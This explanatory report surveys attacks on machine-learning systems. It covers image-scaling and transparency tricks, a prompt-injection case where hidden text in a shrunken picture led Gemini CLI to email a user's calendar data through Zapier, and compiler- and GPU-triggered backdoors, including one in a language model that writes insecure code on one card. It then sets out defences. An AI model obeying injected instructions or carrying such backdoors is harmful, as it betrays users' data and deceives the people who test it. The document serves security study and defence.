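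CISA adds AI software to that catalogue when it has evidence of attacks. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that it did so in June for LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models. Attackers also watch for new flaws in model servers. They were using one in LMDeploy, whose image loader would fetch data from private internal addresses, within 13 hours of its disclosure (The Hacker News, 2026). So the lack of reports about vLLM is some evidence that attackers have not used the video flaw widely, but it doesn't rule out a few careful attacks, because the catalogue contains only detected cases.

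### Systems that use only their own camera

Decoder bugs are mostly irrelevant when a factory camera is wired to its own computer, the computer opens no uploaded files, and an attacker can only stand in front of the lens. The camera's software writes the headers and size fields, and nothing in the scene can put a false number there. If the camera sends uncompressed frames of a fixed size, the receiving program also has very little to decode.

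The protection disappears if the attacker can reach the cable or the network. Wu and colleagues placed a small computer in a camera cable and used it to send valid frames with an added pattern. A similar device could send malformed frames, although they did not try this. A compromised sensor or pictures sent straight to the server, the other two routes described in the first section, could also deliver malformed data. Authentication on the link would block frames from a device in the cable, provided the receiver checked each frame before decoding it.

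Few systems take input only from their camera. A door camera that recognises residents needs photographs of them, which someone may upload as files. An attacker's text can also enter through the lens, as it did on the Wyze V3 Pro, which read the name of the Wi-Fi network from a QR code.

### Whether an attacker would bother with predictions

Someone who can run commands on a server may gain more from stealing passwords or renting out its processors than from changing a model's answers, and recent attacks support this view. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) describes how criminals broke into servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and used them to flood other networks with traffic. The security firm Wiz set up decoy AI servers, and the resulting attacks included credential theft and cryptocurrency mining, according to eSecurity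 Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

We can learn little from these cases about attackers who want a particular decision. A decoy server makes no real decisions, such as approving loans or opening doors, so nobody gains by changing its answers. The group behind the Shanghai tax fraud wanted the face check to accept a false identity, and general control of a server would have been useful to them mainly for that purpose.

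An attacker could use the rendering bug in OpenCV to hide a face, or cause wrong groupings in Malheur, but could not run a command in either case. Stevens and colleagues argue that an attacker may even prefer a bug that only corrupts results, because defences designed to detect intruders running commands will miss it. They suggest that a hostile state could also use this kind of bug outside machine learning, to subtly skew a long supercomputer simulation, where checking the result would mean paying to run it again.

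## Images that look different to the model than to people

The OpenCV rendering bug gave a face detector a damaged picture, but a model can also receive the wrong picture when every program in the chain works as documented. Preprocessing, written *pre* in the first section's formula, discards part of the file's contents. An attacker can make a file in which people mostly see the part that preprocessing discards, while the model receives the rest. The attacker doesn't need to corrupt memory or know the model's weights.

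### Shrinking a picture by skipping pixels

Many image models accept pictures of only one size. VGG19, a common image classifier, takes 224 × 224 pixels, so software has to shrink almost any photograph before the model can use it. Even a system with its own camera may need this step. In 2019, Qixue Xiao, Yufei Chen and colleagues examined sample self-driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA that accepted images of 200 × 66 pixels. None of the cameras NVIDIA recommended produced images of that size. Their paper on image scaling, *Seeing is Not Believing*, is separate from the robot study of the same title described earlier.

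The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies one source pixel for each output pixel and discards the rest. Reducing a picture from 2,240 × 2,240 pixels to 224 × 224 keeps every tenth pixel in every tenth row, so only 50,176 of the 5,017,600 pixels, or 1%, are used.

An attacker can write a picture of a wolf into those 50,176 pixels and leave the other 99% showing a sheep. A person sees the sheep, perhaps with a faint grid of dots, but the model receives only the wolf. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early account of the attack, gives the example of a 4 × 4 picture reduced to 2 × 2. Three quarters of the original pixels don't affect the result, so the attacker can use them as camouflage.

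The model then correctly labels its input "wolf". The attacker has to know the model's input size and the scaling method, but the same file works against any model that shares both.

### Calculating the smallest change

Other scaling methods mix several neighbouring pixels, so the attacker can't simply paste in the hidden picture. He has to calculate which pixels to change and by how much. If S is the source picture that people should see, T the small target picture that the model should receive, and Δ the change to the source, the problem is to

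minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

The first expression sums the squared pixel changes, so making it small keeps the altered picture close to the original. The second is the largest difference at any one pixel between the shrunken picture and the target, and it must stay within the tolerance ε, which *Seeing is Not Believing* set at 1% of the brightness range. Every altered pixel must also remain a valid brightness value, typically from 0 to 255.

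A computer can solve this quickly because common scaling methods only multiply and add. For an attack picture A,

scale(A) = L × A × R

where L and R are tables of fixed weights that depend on the method and the two sizes. The attacker can calculate them from open-source code, or recover them by shrinking a test picture and examining the result. He can then solve the problem one column and one row at a time.

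A single output pixel shows where the changes go. Suppose the scaling method gives source pixel i the weight wᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the output has to change by d. Ignoring the tolerance and the limits on brightness, the smallest change that achieves this is

Δᵢ = d × wᵢ / (w₁² + w₂² + …)

Pixels with large weights therefore change most, and pixels with no weight stay as they were.

### Why averaging blocks the attack

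Suppose an attacker wants a block of 10 × 10 source pixels, all with a brightness of 200, to become one output pixel with a brightness of 50. Nearest-neighbour scaling gives one source pixel a weight of 1 and the other 99 a weight of 0. The attacker changes that one pixel from 200 to 50, which lowers the block's average brightness only to 198.5. From a normal distance, the block looks the same as before.

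Area scaling averages all the pixels in the block, giving each a weight of 1/100. The formula now requires all 100 pixels to fall by 150, so the whole block turns dark. The attacker could distribute the change differently, but the average would still have to be 50, because the model receives the average. Someone looking at the picture from a distance sees roughly the same average, so they can see the hidden picture too.

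Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, generalised this to other methods. They describe a scaling method by its kernel width σ, the width of the window of source pixels that it combines into one output pixel. If the source is β times as wide and high as the output, the share of source pixels that the method uses is at most

r = (σ / β)²

If a scaling method uses few of the original pixels, the attacker can leave the rest unchanged to hide the altered ones. The table applies this limit to the reduction from 2,240 to 224 pixels (β = 10), using the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in three libraries.

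| Scaling method | OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 4% | All |
| Bicubic | 16% | All |
| Area | All | All |

In all three libraries, the window for area scaling widens as the picture gets larger. Pillow also widens its window for bilinear and bicubic scaling, while OpenCV and TensorFlow kept theirs fixed for both. Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow all used bilinear scaling by default, but PyTorch relied on Pillow and Caffe on OpenCV. Two developers who both chose "bilinear" could therefore have very different protection.

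Quiring and colleagues tested the attack with 600 source pictures and the VGG19 classifier. The shrunken pictures were classified as the attacker intended with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three libraries, although the success rate was only 87% with Pillow's bilinear scaling. The researchers also asked 36 people what they saw in a sample of the full-size pictures. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the participants always noticed the hidden object. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, they missed it in most pictures that were more than five times as wide and high as the model's input. The question listed the hidden object among three possible answers, so ordinary users might miss hidden objects even more often.

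### Four cloud services in 2019

Commercial services don't usually publish their input size or scaling method, but there are few likely combinations. *Seeing is Not Believing* describes a search through 600 combinations of 100 sizes, two libraries and three methods. Each test picture contained four hidden animals, each of which would appear under only one combination, so the search needed 150 pictures per service. It took a few minutes and worked on image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent.

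They then hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other subjects. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for every picture. Azure returned several kinds of description, and it tagged more than 60% of the pictures "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

This is strong evidence that the services analysed the hidden picture, but weaker evidence that people would have been deceived. The photographs were 800 × 600 pixels, between two and four times the width and height of the services' inputs, whereas most of Quiring's participants stopped noticing the hidden object at a ratio of five. A real attacker could increase the ratio by choosing a larger photograph.

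The three Chinese companies confirmed the problem and were working on fixes when the paper appeared. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions with the researchers.

An attacker can also hide pictures in a model's training data. A reviewer might see a correctly labelled sheep, while the model learns to associate that label with a wolf. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) examines this method, including its use to plant backdoors, which make a trained model misbehave when a particular pattern appears in its input. The scaling attack keeps the pattern out of the full-size training pictures, where a reviewer might notice it.

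### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

A language model that accepts images can read the text in them, and it may follow it as if the user had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that an attacker can use image scaling to hide such instructions from the user.

The security company demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, a program for using Google's Gemini models from a command line. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets AI tools operate other applications. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless at full size. When the software shrank the picture, instructions to use Zapier appeared in it, and the model emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The default settings for the Zapier connection allowed every such action without the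 user's approval.

To hide the text, the researchers chose a picture with large dark areas and slightly changed the pixels that carried the most weight in bicubic scaling. Scaling the picture down turned the dark background red, and black letters stood out against it. The researchers first had to identify each service's scaling method, using test pictures such as checkerboards and concentric circles, which each method distorts differently.

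The attack also worked on

- Gemini's web interface;
- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line tool;
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers, running a Gemini model;
- Google Assistant on an Android phone;
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company.

Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture even though the model had received the smaller version, so a careful user would have checked the wrong image. SecurityWeek points out that on a command line, the user may not see the smaller version.

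Trail of Bits gives no success rates and includes no replies from Google or Genspark. The demonstrations show that hidden text could reach these services in August 2025, but not how reliably the models obeyed it or whether the services still behave this way. The calendar theft depended on the automatic approval. If the program had asked before sending the email, the user would have had a chance to stop it, even without noticing the hidden text.

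### Pictures hidden by transparency

A picture can be misleading at its original size too. Formats such as PNG can store a transparency value for each pixel, called the alpha channel, alongside its colour. A web browser uses this value to blend the pixel with the background:

seen = a × F + (1 − a) × B

F is the shade stored in the file and B is the shade of the background, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The alpha value a runs from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (solid).

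Many image-recognition programs read a pixel's stored brightness, F, and discard its opacity, a. Suppose a pixel has F = 0.2 and a = 0.25, and the browser shows it on a white background, which has brightness B = 1. A person sees 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, a light grey, but the model receives 0.2, which is nearly black.

Xia and Chen (2025), in *AlphaDog*, used this to store one picture in F and show people another. On a white background, the attacker finds the alpha value for each pixel by rearranging the formula:

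a = (1 − seen) / (1 − F)

This requires no search and no contact with the model. An ordinary laptop took about 13 milliseconds per picture.

Because alpha can't exceed 1, the hidden picture has to be at least as dark as the visible one at every point. Xia and Chen therefore compressed the hidden picture into the darkest fifth of the brightness range. The method also works only on grey parts of an image, because the attacker can't adjust red, green and blue separately with a single alpha value. It can still be used on X-rays, black-and-white photographs and parts of road signs.

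### What the AlphaDog tests measured

Xia and Chen examined 80 open-source models and 20 commercial services and found that 98 of the 100 discarded the alpha channel. The researchers made 6,500 attack images and reported a 100% success rate on systems that accepted the file format. ChatGPT read a 20 mph speed limit as 75 mph, Amazon Rekognition identified a photograph of Joe Biden as Barack Obama, and Google's Bard found a dislocation in an X-ray of a healthy hand.

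A rate of 100% is less surprising than it sounds, because once the software discards the alpha channel, the model receives a clear picture of whatever the attacker chose, which it is built to recognise. The result measures how programs read files, and the 80 open-source models are not independent confirmations of it because many of them use the same few libraries to do so. OpenCV's usual function for opening an image, for example, leaves out the alpha channel by default.

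The two exceptions, both from Google, blended the picture with a plain black or white background. They were still vulnerable, because an attacker who knows the background can include it in the calculation. If the service uses black and the person's browser uses white, then for a pixel with F = 0.5 and a = 0.4, the model receives 0.2 and the person sees 0.8, the same mismatch as before.

In a small trial, all 20 people named the visible picture and noticed nothing odd. But the disguise depends on the background, and Windows 10's Photos app uses a dark grey of about 0.25. Two pixels with hidden shades of 0 and 0.2, both made to look like 0.4 on white, would appear in that app as about 0.10 and 0.21, so traces of the hidden picture could show. Xia and Chen consider their pictures stealthy on grey as well, but they base this on a numerical comparison of pixels.

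Google, Amazon and Microsoft told the researchers they were working on the issue, and Microsoft considered the finding for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a security flaw. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) has since extended the attack from still images to object detection in video.

### Fonts, sound and other formats

The same kind of mismatch can occur in other files, such as PDFs. A PDF stores codes for its characters and a font that draws them, so someone who alters the font can make the page display different words from the ones a program extracts. *Seeing is Not Believing* reports that Ian Markwood and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 against services that process documents.

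Pictures can carry instructions of this kind too. An orientation tag specifies how far to turn a photograph before displaying it, and a colour profile specifies how to translate the stored numbers into colours. If an image viewer follows the orientation tag but the program that feeds the model ignores it, the person sees an upright face and the model receives a sideways one. In the phone apps that Sang and colleagues altered, a wrong rotation value was enough to stop face detection.

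Audio software often reduces the number of samples per second in a recording, much as image software reduces the number of pixels. If a program cuts a recording from 48,000 samples a second to 16,000 by keeping every third one, a 15,000-hertz tone that many adults can barely hear becomes a clearly audible 1,000-hertz tone. Well-written software filters out the high tones before dropping samples, which serves the same purpose as averaging pixels. Black Hat's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a conference talk on the Trail of Bits research, lists audio transformations among the steps attackers could use for prompt injection.

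*Seeing is Not Believing* describes a related attack on voice assistants, the DolphinAttack, in which researchers transmitted spoken commands by ultrasound, which people cannot hear. Assistants including Apple's Siri accepted the commands. This attack enters through the microphone, so checking the format of audio files would not stop it.

Kang Li, who worked on both the 2017 study of framework flaws and the 2019 scaling paper, described the wider problem in a 2018 talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, *Beyond Adversarial Learning Security Risks in AI Implementations*. Li reported that new image and voice applications made strong assumptions about the format of their input, which attackers could easily exploit to change the result. In the talk's summary, Li also claimed that software bugs and missing input checks are much more dangerous than weaknesses in a model. The summary names no applications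 and gives no measurements, so it is better evidence that attackers can exploit these assumptions than that software flaws are the greater danger.

### Flaws or design choices

The developers of a scaling library can reasonably say that it contains no bug. Nearest-neighbour scaling skips pixels by design to save time, and ordinary photographs still look right. Discarding transparency is a sensible default for a program that takes three colour values per pixel. The designers assumed that pictures came from cameras and honest users.

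Under the CVE Program's definition, a flaw is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to cause harm, and that depends on how an application uses the library. A program that makes thumbnails for a photo album can skip pixels safely. The same function in a content filter lets someone publish a picture that the filter never examined. The mismatch therefore makes more sense as a vulnerability in the filter than in the library. The cloud companies' responses in 2019 fit this view, since they accepted responsibility for services built on scaling methods that worked as designed.

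*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) treats the problem as one of input sanitisation, the ordinary security practice of cleaning untrusted data before using it. This approach is hopeful because engineers can calculate exactly which pixels a scaling method uses, while nobody can yet do the equivalent for everything a large model has learned. Quiring and colleagues make the same comparison and conclude that careful analysis could also prevent attacks on other preprocessing steps.

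### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | Hidden by scaling | Hidden by transparency | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average all pixels | Makes the hidden picture visible to people | No effect | Slower, and may blur detail |
| Rebuild the pixels that scaling uses | Removes the hidden picture | No effect | Slower still for large pictures |
| Limit upload size and don't shrink | Prevents it | No effect | Rejects large pictures |
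| Flatten transparency once, for people and model | No effect | Prevents it | Loses the transparency |
| Show the exact picture the model received | Reveals it | Reveals it | Somebody has to look |

Area scaling is the easiest fix because the main libraries already include it. It is slower than skipping pixels, which may matter in a real-time system. The altered pixels still contribute to the average, so traces of the attack remain. In Quiring's tests, these traces were too weak to produce the attacker's chosen label, but they sometimes caused a different wrong label.

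Quiring and colleagues remove the traces by replacing each pixel that the scaling method will use with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours that the method also uses. An attacker would have to change about half the pixels in each neighbourhood to control the median, which would leave visible marks. The researchers report that the filter worked even against attackers who knew about it.

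Trail of Bits advises against relying on a safer scaling method and recommends limiting the size of uploads instead. It was defending against hidden instructions, which only have to be legible, while Quiring's tests measured whether a whole hidden object could change a classifier's answer. A language model may be able to read text too faint for a person to notice, whichever method shrinks the picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) agrees that existing defences easily block plain scaling attacks, but proposes an attack that combines the weakness in scaling with an adversarial example.

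Discarding an image's transparency helps only if people see the result too, because discarding it from the model's copy alone creates the mismatch that AlphaDog exploits. A service should blend each image with one background when it arrives, save the result without an alpha channel, and show that version to both the model and the people viewing it. A hospital or content filter that doesn't need transparency could reject files that contain it.

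A service can also try to detect altered pictures. *Seeing is Not Believing* compares the range of brightness values before and after scaling. In one example, their similarity was 0.96 for an ordinary picture and 0.50 for an attack. This comparison would probably work less well if the attacker hid something small. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) considers attacks like this, which change only part of the picture. To detect attacks that use transparency, Xia and Chen blend each picture with 256 shades of grey and look for an unusually clean separation between the visible and hidden brightness values. Their detector correctly classified all 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 attack pictures, but they had made the attack pictures themselves.

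Showing users the exact picture the model receives is the only repair in the table that covers both attacks. The preview has to be made from the model's final input values, because one that still contained an alpha channel would mislead the user in the same way. A preview works well for someone who uploads one picture to an assistant, but not for a filter that handles millions without human review. Even an attentive user can miss faint text, so Trail of Bits considers it more important to stop text in a picture from triggering a sensitive action, such as sending calendar data, without the user's explicit approval.

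## Calculation errors in frameworks and compilers

Even if a model receives exactly the picture that people see, its answer can depend on the software that does the arithmetic. A computer can only approximate the mathematical function *f* in the first section's formula, and programs differ in how they do so. The weights stay the same, unlike in attacks that alter them in memory.

A framework runs a model as a series of operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or replacing negative values with zero, and has a ready-made function for each. A deep learning compiler translates the whole model into a program for one type of processor. It merges operations where it can, which engineers call fusion, then divides the work among the processor's cores. The compiled model runs faster, and a phone often can't run a PyTorch model that hasn't been compiled.

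### How rounding can change a label

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, and the 16-bit format keeps about three. The computer rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result.

Suppose a door camera's computer rounds every result to three digits. The score for "pet" is 10.1, and the score for "person" is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04. The exact sum is 10.16, so "person" should win. If the program starts with 10.0, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, and "pet" wins. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16, and the final sum of 10.16 rounds to 10.2, so "person" wins.

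| Order of addition | Person | Pet | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number first | 10.0 | 10.1 | Pet |
| Smallest numbers first | 10.2 | 10.1 | Person |

Two processors can add the same numbers in different orders because they divide the work differently. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added up 10,000 squares of 0.01 on each of two NVIDIA graphics cards. The sum should be exactly 1, but an A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

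In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled three image classifiers with three compilers and gave each version 100 ordinary pictures. The compiled models' outputs always differed from the originals', but by less than a millionth, and the labels always matched. Differences this small can change a label only when the two highest scores are almost equal.

Changing the number format can cause larger differences. In one test, a converter that moved a model from TensorFlow to PyTorch changed an operation from 16-bit to 64-bit numbers, and nine of the ten outputs then differed from the originals by up to 0.039. The scikit-learn bug that Stevens and colleagues reported in 2017 also changed predictions because of lost precision.

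### How one invalid value spreads

The largest number the 16-bit format can hold is 65,504. Classifiers usually turn a score s into a probability by calculating eˢ and dividing by the total for all classes. For a score of 12, eˢ is about 162,755, which is too large, so the computer stores infinity. Dividing infinity by infinity then gives NaN ("not a number"), which marks an invalid result. Carefully written software avoids this by first subtracting the highest score from all the scores, which keeps every eˢ at 1 or below without changing the probabilities.

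A single NaN can ruin a whole layer. Suppose a layer receives the values 2, NaN and 1, and calculates two weighted sums:

0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × NaN + 1 × 1 = NaN

1 × 2 + 0 × NaN + 3 × 1 = NaN

The second sum gives the invalid input a weight of zero, but zero times NaN is still NaN. If every later layer also combines all its inputs, the final score will be NaN too. A door camera that sends an alert when the score is at least 0.5 will then stay silent, because checking whether NaN is at least or below a number always returns false. If the programmer had instead set it to ignore scores below 0.5 and send an alert otherwise, NaN would trigger an alert.

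Frameworks don't always mark invalid results the same way. The arccosine function accepts only numbers from −1 to 1. *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2023) found that, for an input outside this range, PyTorch returned NaN but TensorFlow returned −2,147,483,648. A safety check that looks for NaN would miss TensorFlow's result.

### Comparing equivalent functions in six frameworks

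Developers often train a model in one framework and run it in another, using a converter to replace each function with its equivalent. Deng and colleagues used the replacement rules in eight converters to find functions that should give the same results. They tested 1,658 functions from six frameworks, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime.

Testing with random inputs is inefficient because most functions reject them, so the researchers' tool, TensorScope, worked out from each framework's code and function descriptions which inputs its functions accept. PyTorch's cumulative sum, for example, accepted data with up to four dimensions, while TensorFlow's had no upper limit. Inputs that both versions accept reach more of the code, and inputs that only one accepts are likely to expose a difference. When a function rejected an input, the tool used the error message to correct the input.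 It recorded an inconsistency if the two results differed by more than a set tolerance, usually 0.0001.

After 72 hours, the researchers had found 257 bugs, 230 of them new.

| Effect | Cause or type | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Invalid memory access | 145 |
| Crash | Program aborted | 18 |
| Crash | Arithmetic exception | 14 |
| Inconsistent result | Lost precision | 46 |
| Inconsistent result | Different handling of invalid input | 27 |
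| Inconsistent result | Data in the wrong order | 7 |

Some inconsistencies were much larger than a rounding error. TensorFlow has a function that adjusts image contrast, and the converter to the ONNX format replaced it with four simpler functions. The replacement averaged over the wrong dimensions when the data had more than three dimensions, so its results were off by as much as 12.

Eight of the bugs received CVE numbers. Five were missing input checks in TensorFlow, and three let an attacker run code through PyTorch or Baidu's Paddle framework. None of the eight was for a wrong numerical result. Stevens and colleagues found the same pattern in 2017. At least one bug that produces wrong results has since received a number, CVE-2025-46148. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes this bug, which made PyTorch's compiler fuse three operations incorrectly and produce wrong outputs.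 PyTorch's developers gave it the highest priority.

### What a 3.5-point loss shows

Deng and colleagues also tested whether such a bug could harm a real model, using a faulty rule in the converter from TensorFlow to ONNX. Many models for phones store their values as whole numbers from 0 to 255 to save memory, and the rule wrongly changed these to 32-bit floating-point numbers.

The researchers converted three image classifiers and tested them on 50,000 pictures. MobileNet's accuracy fell the most, from 72.3% to 68.8%, which meant it misclassified 1,741 more pictures after conversion. The smallest drop among the three was 2.3 percentage points. In one case, the original model identified a snail with a confidence of 0.70, but the converted model called it a bubble.

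Deng and colleagues call this an exploit, but they did not choose which pictures the model would get wrong or what labels it would give them. The 3.5 points measure accidental damage from one faulty rule. An attacker who knew about the bug could collect some of the 1,741 pictures in advance and submit one when he needed an error, but he would have to accept whatever wrong label the model produced. The researchers leave attacks that aim for a particular label to future work.

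A developer could detect the loss of accuracy by running the same test pictures through the model before and after conversion. To avoid detection, an attacker needs a model that is equally accurate in both versions, which he can build if he controls the training.

### A backdoor that appears after compilation

Chen and colleagues trained models that ignored a trigger pattern before compilation but obeyed it afterwards. The compilers were official, unmodified versions.

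The attack amplifies a tiny rounding difference between the original model and the compiled one. Many models contain layers that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. Suppose the trigger produces a value of 5.000000 inside the original model and 5.000002 at the same point in the compiled model. If the attacker sets the model to subtract 5.000001 just before such a layer, the original gets a negative number, which becomes zero, while the compiled model gets 0.000001, which passes through. The attacker then trains the rest of the model to output a label of his choice when it receives this small positive number.

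The researchers first optimised the trigger so that it produced higher values in the first part of the model than ordinary pictures did. They then compiled that part, compared its values with the original's, and searched for a number that separated the two. Once this number is subtracted, only a picture with the trigger should produce a positive signal, and only in the compiled model.

They tested six image classifiers with PyTorch's own compiler, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics card.

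| | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 64–93% | 64–93% |
| Pictures with the trigger given the attacker's label | 0.6–10.8% | 96.6–100% |

The success rates before compilation are about what guessing would produce, since each model had 10, 100 or 200 possible classes. The paper's abstract gives the success rate after compilation as 100%, but the detailed results include a few rates just under 97%. On ordinary pictures, the compiled and uncompiled versions of each model gave the same answer at least 99.91% of the time. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models. The attack also worked with two other compilers and on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, where the trigger was a sentence or a comment in program code.

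The attacker has to train or alter the model, publish it where the victim will download it, and later put the trigger into an input. None of these steps requires access to the victim's computer. The attacker also has to know which compiler the victim will use, although attacks prepared for one compiler sometimes worked with others.

In the image tests, the trigger was a small pattern placed directly in a corner of the picture. If an attacker printed the pattern and held it up to a camera, its pixel values would vary from frame to frame, which could disrupt an attack that depends on small differences.

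Someone who controls a model's training could also plant an ordinary backdoor, which works before and after compilation. A backdoor that works only after compilation is more complicated, and is worthwhile only if the victim checks the original model for backdoors and then trusts the compiled one.

### Near-ties in popular models

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They had no control over how these models were trained. For each model, they altered pictures until the model's two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compilation changed the label. They found pictures whose label changed for 31 of the models. They then replaced as many pixel values in these pictures as they could with random ones, provided that compilation still changed the label at least 80% of the time.

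The researchers call the remaining pixels "natural triggers". These are much weaker than a planted backdoor because they cover a large part of the picture and change the label only between two classes that were already almost tied. Still, the result shows that compilation can change some of a model's answers even when its developers have done nothing wrong.

### The same model on different processors

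A change of processor can also activate a backdoor. Möller and colleagues adjusted a model until it scored two labels almost equally for a chosen picture. They then reordered the model's weights or changed a few bits until two graphics cards gave different answers. This worked in more than 94% of attempts for almost every combination of model and cards, but only for pictures chosen in advance. The attack became ineffective with five pictures in one model.

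*FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without a chosen input. The researchers trained a language model to amplify the rounding differences between two graphics cards until they revealed which card it was running on, and to write insecure code on one of them. On a set of difficult programming tasks, the model wrote vulnerable code 49% of the time on an A100 and 16% on an H200. Before the researchers trained it to write insecure code, the rate was 12%. Someone who tested the model only on an H200 would probably conclude that it was about as safe as before.

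### Testing the version that will run

These attacks are a strong reason to test the compiled model on the type of processor that will run it, because tests of another build may miss a backdoor. Chen and colleagues made one backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics card but only at chance level in the other five setups, including the same compiler on an ordinary processor.

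An accuracy test on the compiled model is not enough, though, because the attack doesn't affect the model's output on ordinary pictures. The tester also has to look for triggers, and compilation makes this harder. Some detectors search for a trigger by calculating how each pixel affects the output, but compilers usually remove the functions needed for that calculation. A tester can still use methods that need only the model's outputs.

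### Comparing builds

Developers can also run the same inputs through several builds and look for differences in the outputs. *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024) describes an early tool, CRADLE, that compared the outputs of each layer in three frameworks and found 12 bugs.

When builds disagree, a tester needs at least three to work out which one is probably wrong. If the outputs are 1.00, 1.00 and 1.20, the two largest differences both involve the third build, so the error is likely there. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) uses this rule, and also treats a framework as faulty if it returns NaN when the others don't. The comparison can still point to the wrong framework if two frameworks share a faulty library.

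This method works well for finding ordinary bugs. The tool in *May the Feedback Be with You!* compared two ways of running the same model and led to 104 bug reports, 93 of which developers confirmed.

Comparing outputs to find errors is much less effective against a hidden backdoor. The tester has to tolerate small differences because harmless rounding would otherwise cause constant false alarms, and the compilation attack starts with a difference that any practical tolerance would allow. The difference becomes large only when the trigger is present, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is very unlikely to produce it by chance.

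A service could instead run every live input through both the original and the compiled model, and hold back any decision on which they disagree. This should catch most uses of the compilation backdoor, because the original would usually still give the correct label. But running the slower original as well loses the speed gained by compilation, so this check makes most sense for rare, important decisions.

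### Reproducible compilation

Compilation is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same model with the same tools and settings gets an identical file. An outside tester can then confirm that the program a company runs is the one the tester examined, and that nobody has tampered with the compiler. Compilation is harder to reproduce when the compiler tunes its output by trial runs on the hardware, as TVM can, unless it saves the tuning results.

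Reproducible compilation would not stop the attack by Chen and colleagues. Their compilers were genuine, so every honest repetition would produce the same backdoor.

A stronger requirement is that different builds and processors give identical answers down to the last bit, which would leave these attacks no difference to exploit. Möller and colleagues found that two versions of the A100 gave identical results with the classifier ResNet-18, and the attack failed for that pair. Meeting this requirement would slow the software, because it would have to add numbers in a fixed order even where another order runs faster on the processor.

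Higher precision alone is a less reliable remedy. Loose and colleagues made a model mark its answers with an invisible character that depended on the graphics card. When they switched the model to 32-bit arithmetic, the share of prompts that got the right mark on both cards fell from 100% to below 1%. But Möller and Chen each built backdoors that worked in 32-bit arithmetic. The switch probably helped because the attacker had not prepared for it, and Loose and colleagues accept that a better-prepared attacker might get around it.

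Further training can also disturb the small differences that these backdoors depend on. In Möller's tests, a single training step on clean data left at most 6% of the backdoors working. Chen's backdoors were more resistant. On one model, further training reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 24%, compared with about 10% for a clean model.

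## Model weights changed in graphics memory

The compilation and hardware backdoors work only in models that the attacker has prepared in advance. An attacker who can write to a running model's memory can change the weights of a model that had no backdoor. Unlike tampering with a model file before a server loads it, this leaves the copy on disk correct, so checking the file does not reveal the change.

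A graphics card has its own memory, separate from the computer's main memory. When a service starts, it copies the model's weights there and keeps them between requests to save time, as Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) explain in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*. At an assumed 2 gigabytes a second, a 16-gigabyte model would take 8 seconds to load, which is too long to repeat for every picture.

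The model recalculates its scores for every picture, but inference only reads the weights. A changed weight therefore affects every later input from every user until the service reloads the model.

### What one flipped bit does

The common 16-bit floating-point format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary values,

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

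where E and M are the exponent and fraction bits, read as whole numbers. For 0.5, M is 0 and E is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

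A layer multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products. With an input of 0.2, the original weight contributes 0.1 to the sum. After the worst flip, it contributes about 6,554, which is far larger than the other terms, and later layers pass the error on. After a flip in the lowest fraction bit, it contributes about 0.1001, a difference that rarely changes a label.

The direction of the flip matters too. Nearly all trained weights are between −2 and 2, and any weight in that range has a 0 as its highest exponent bit. A memory cell that can only change from 1 to 0 therefore can't cause this damage.

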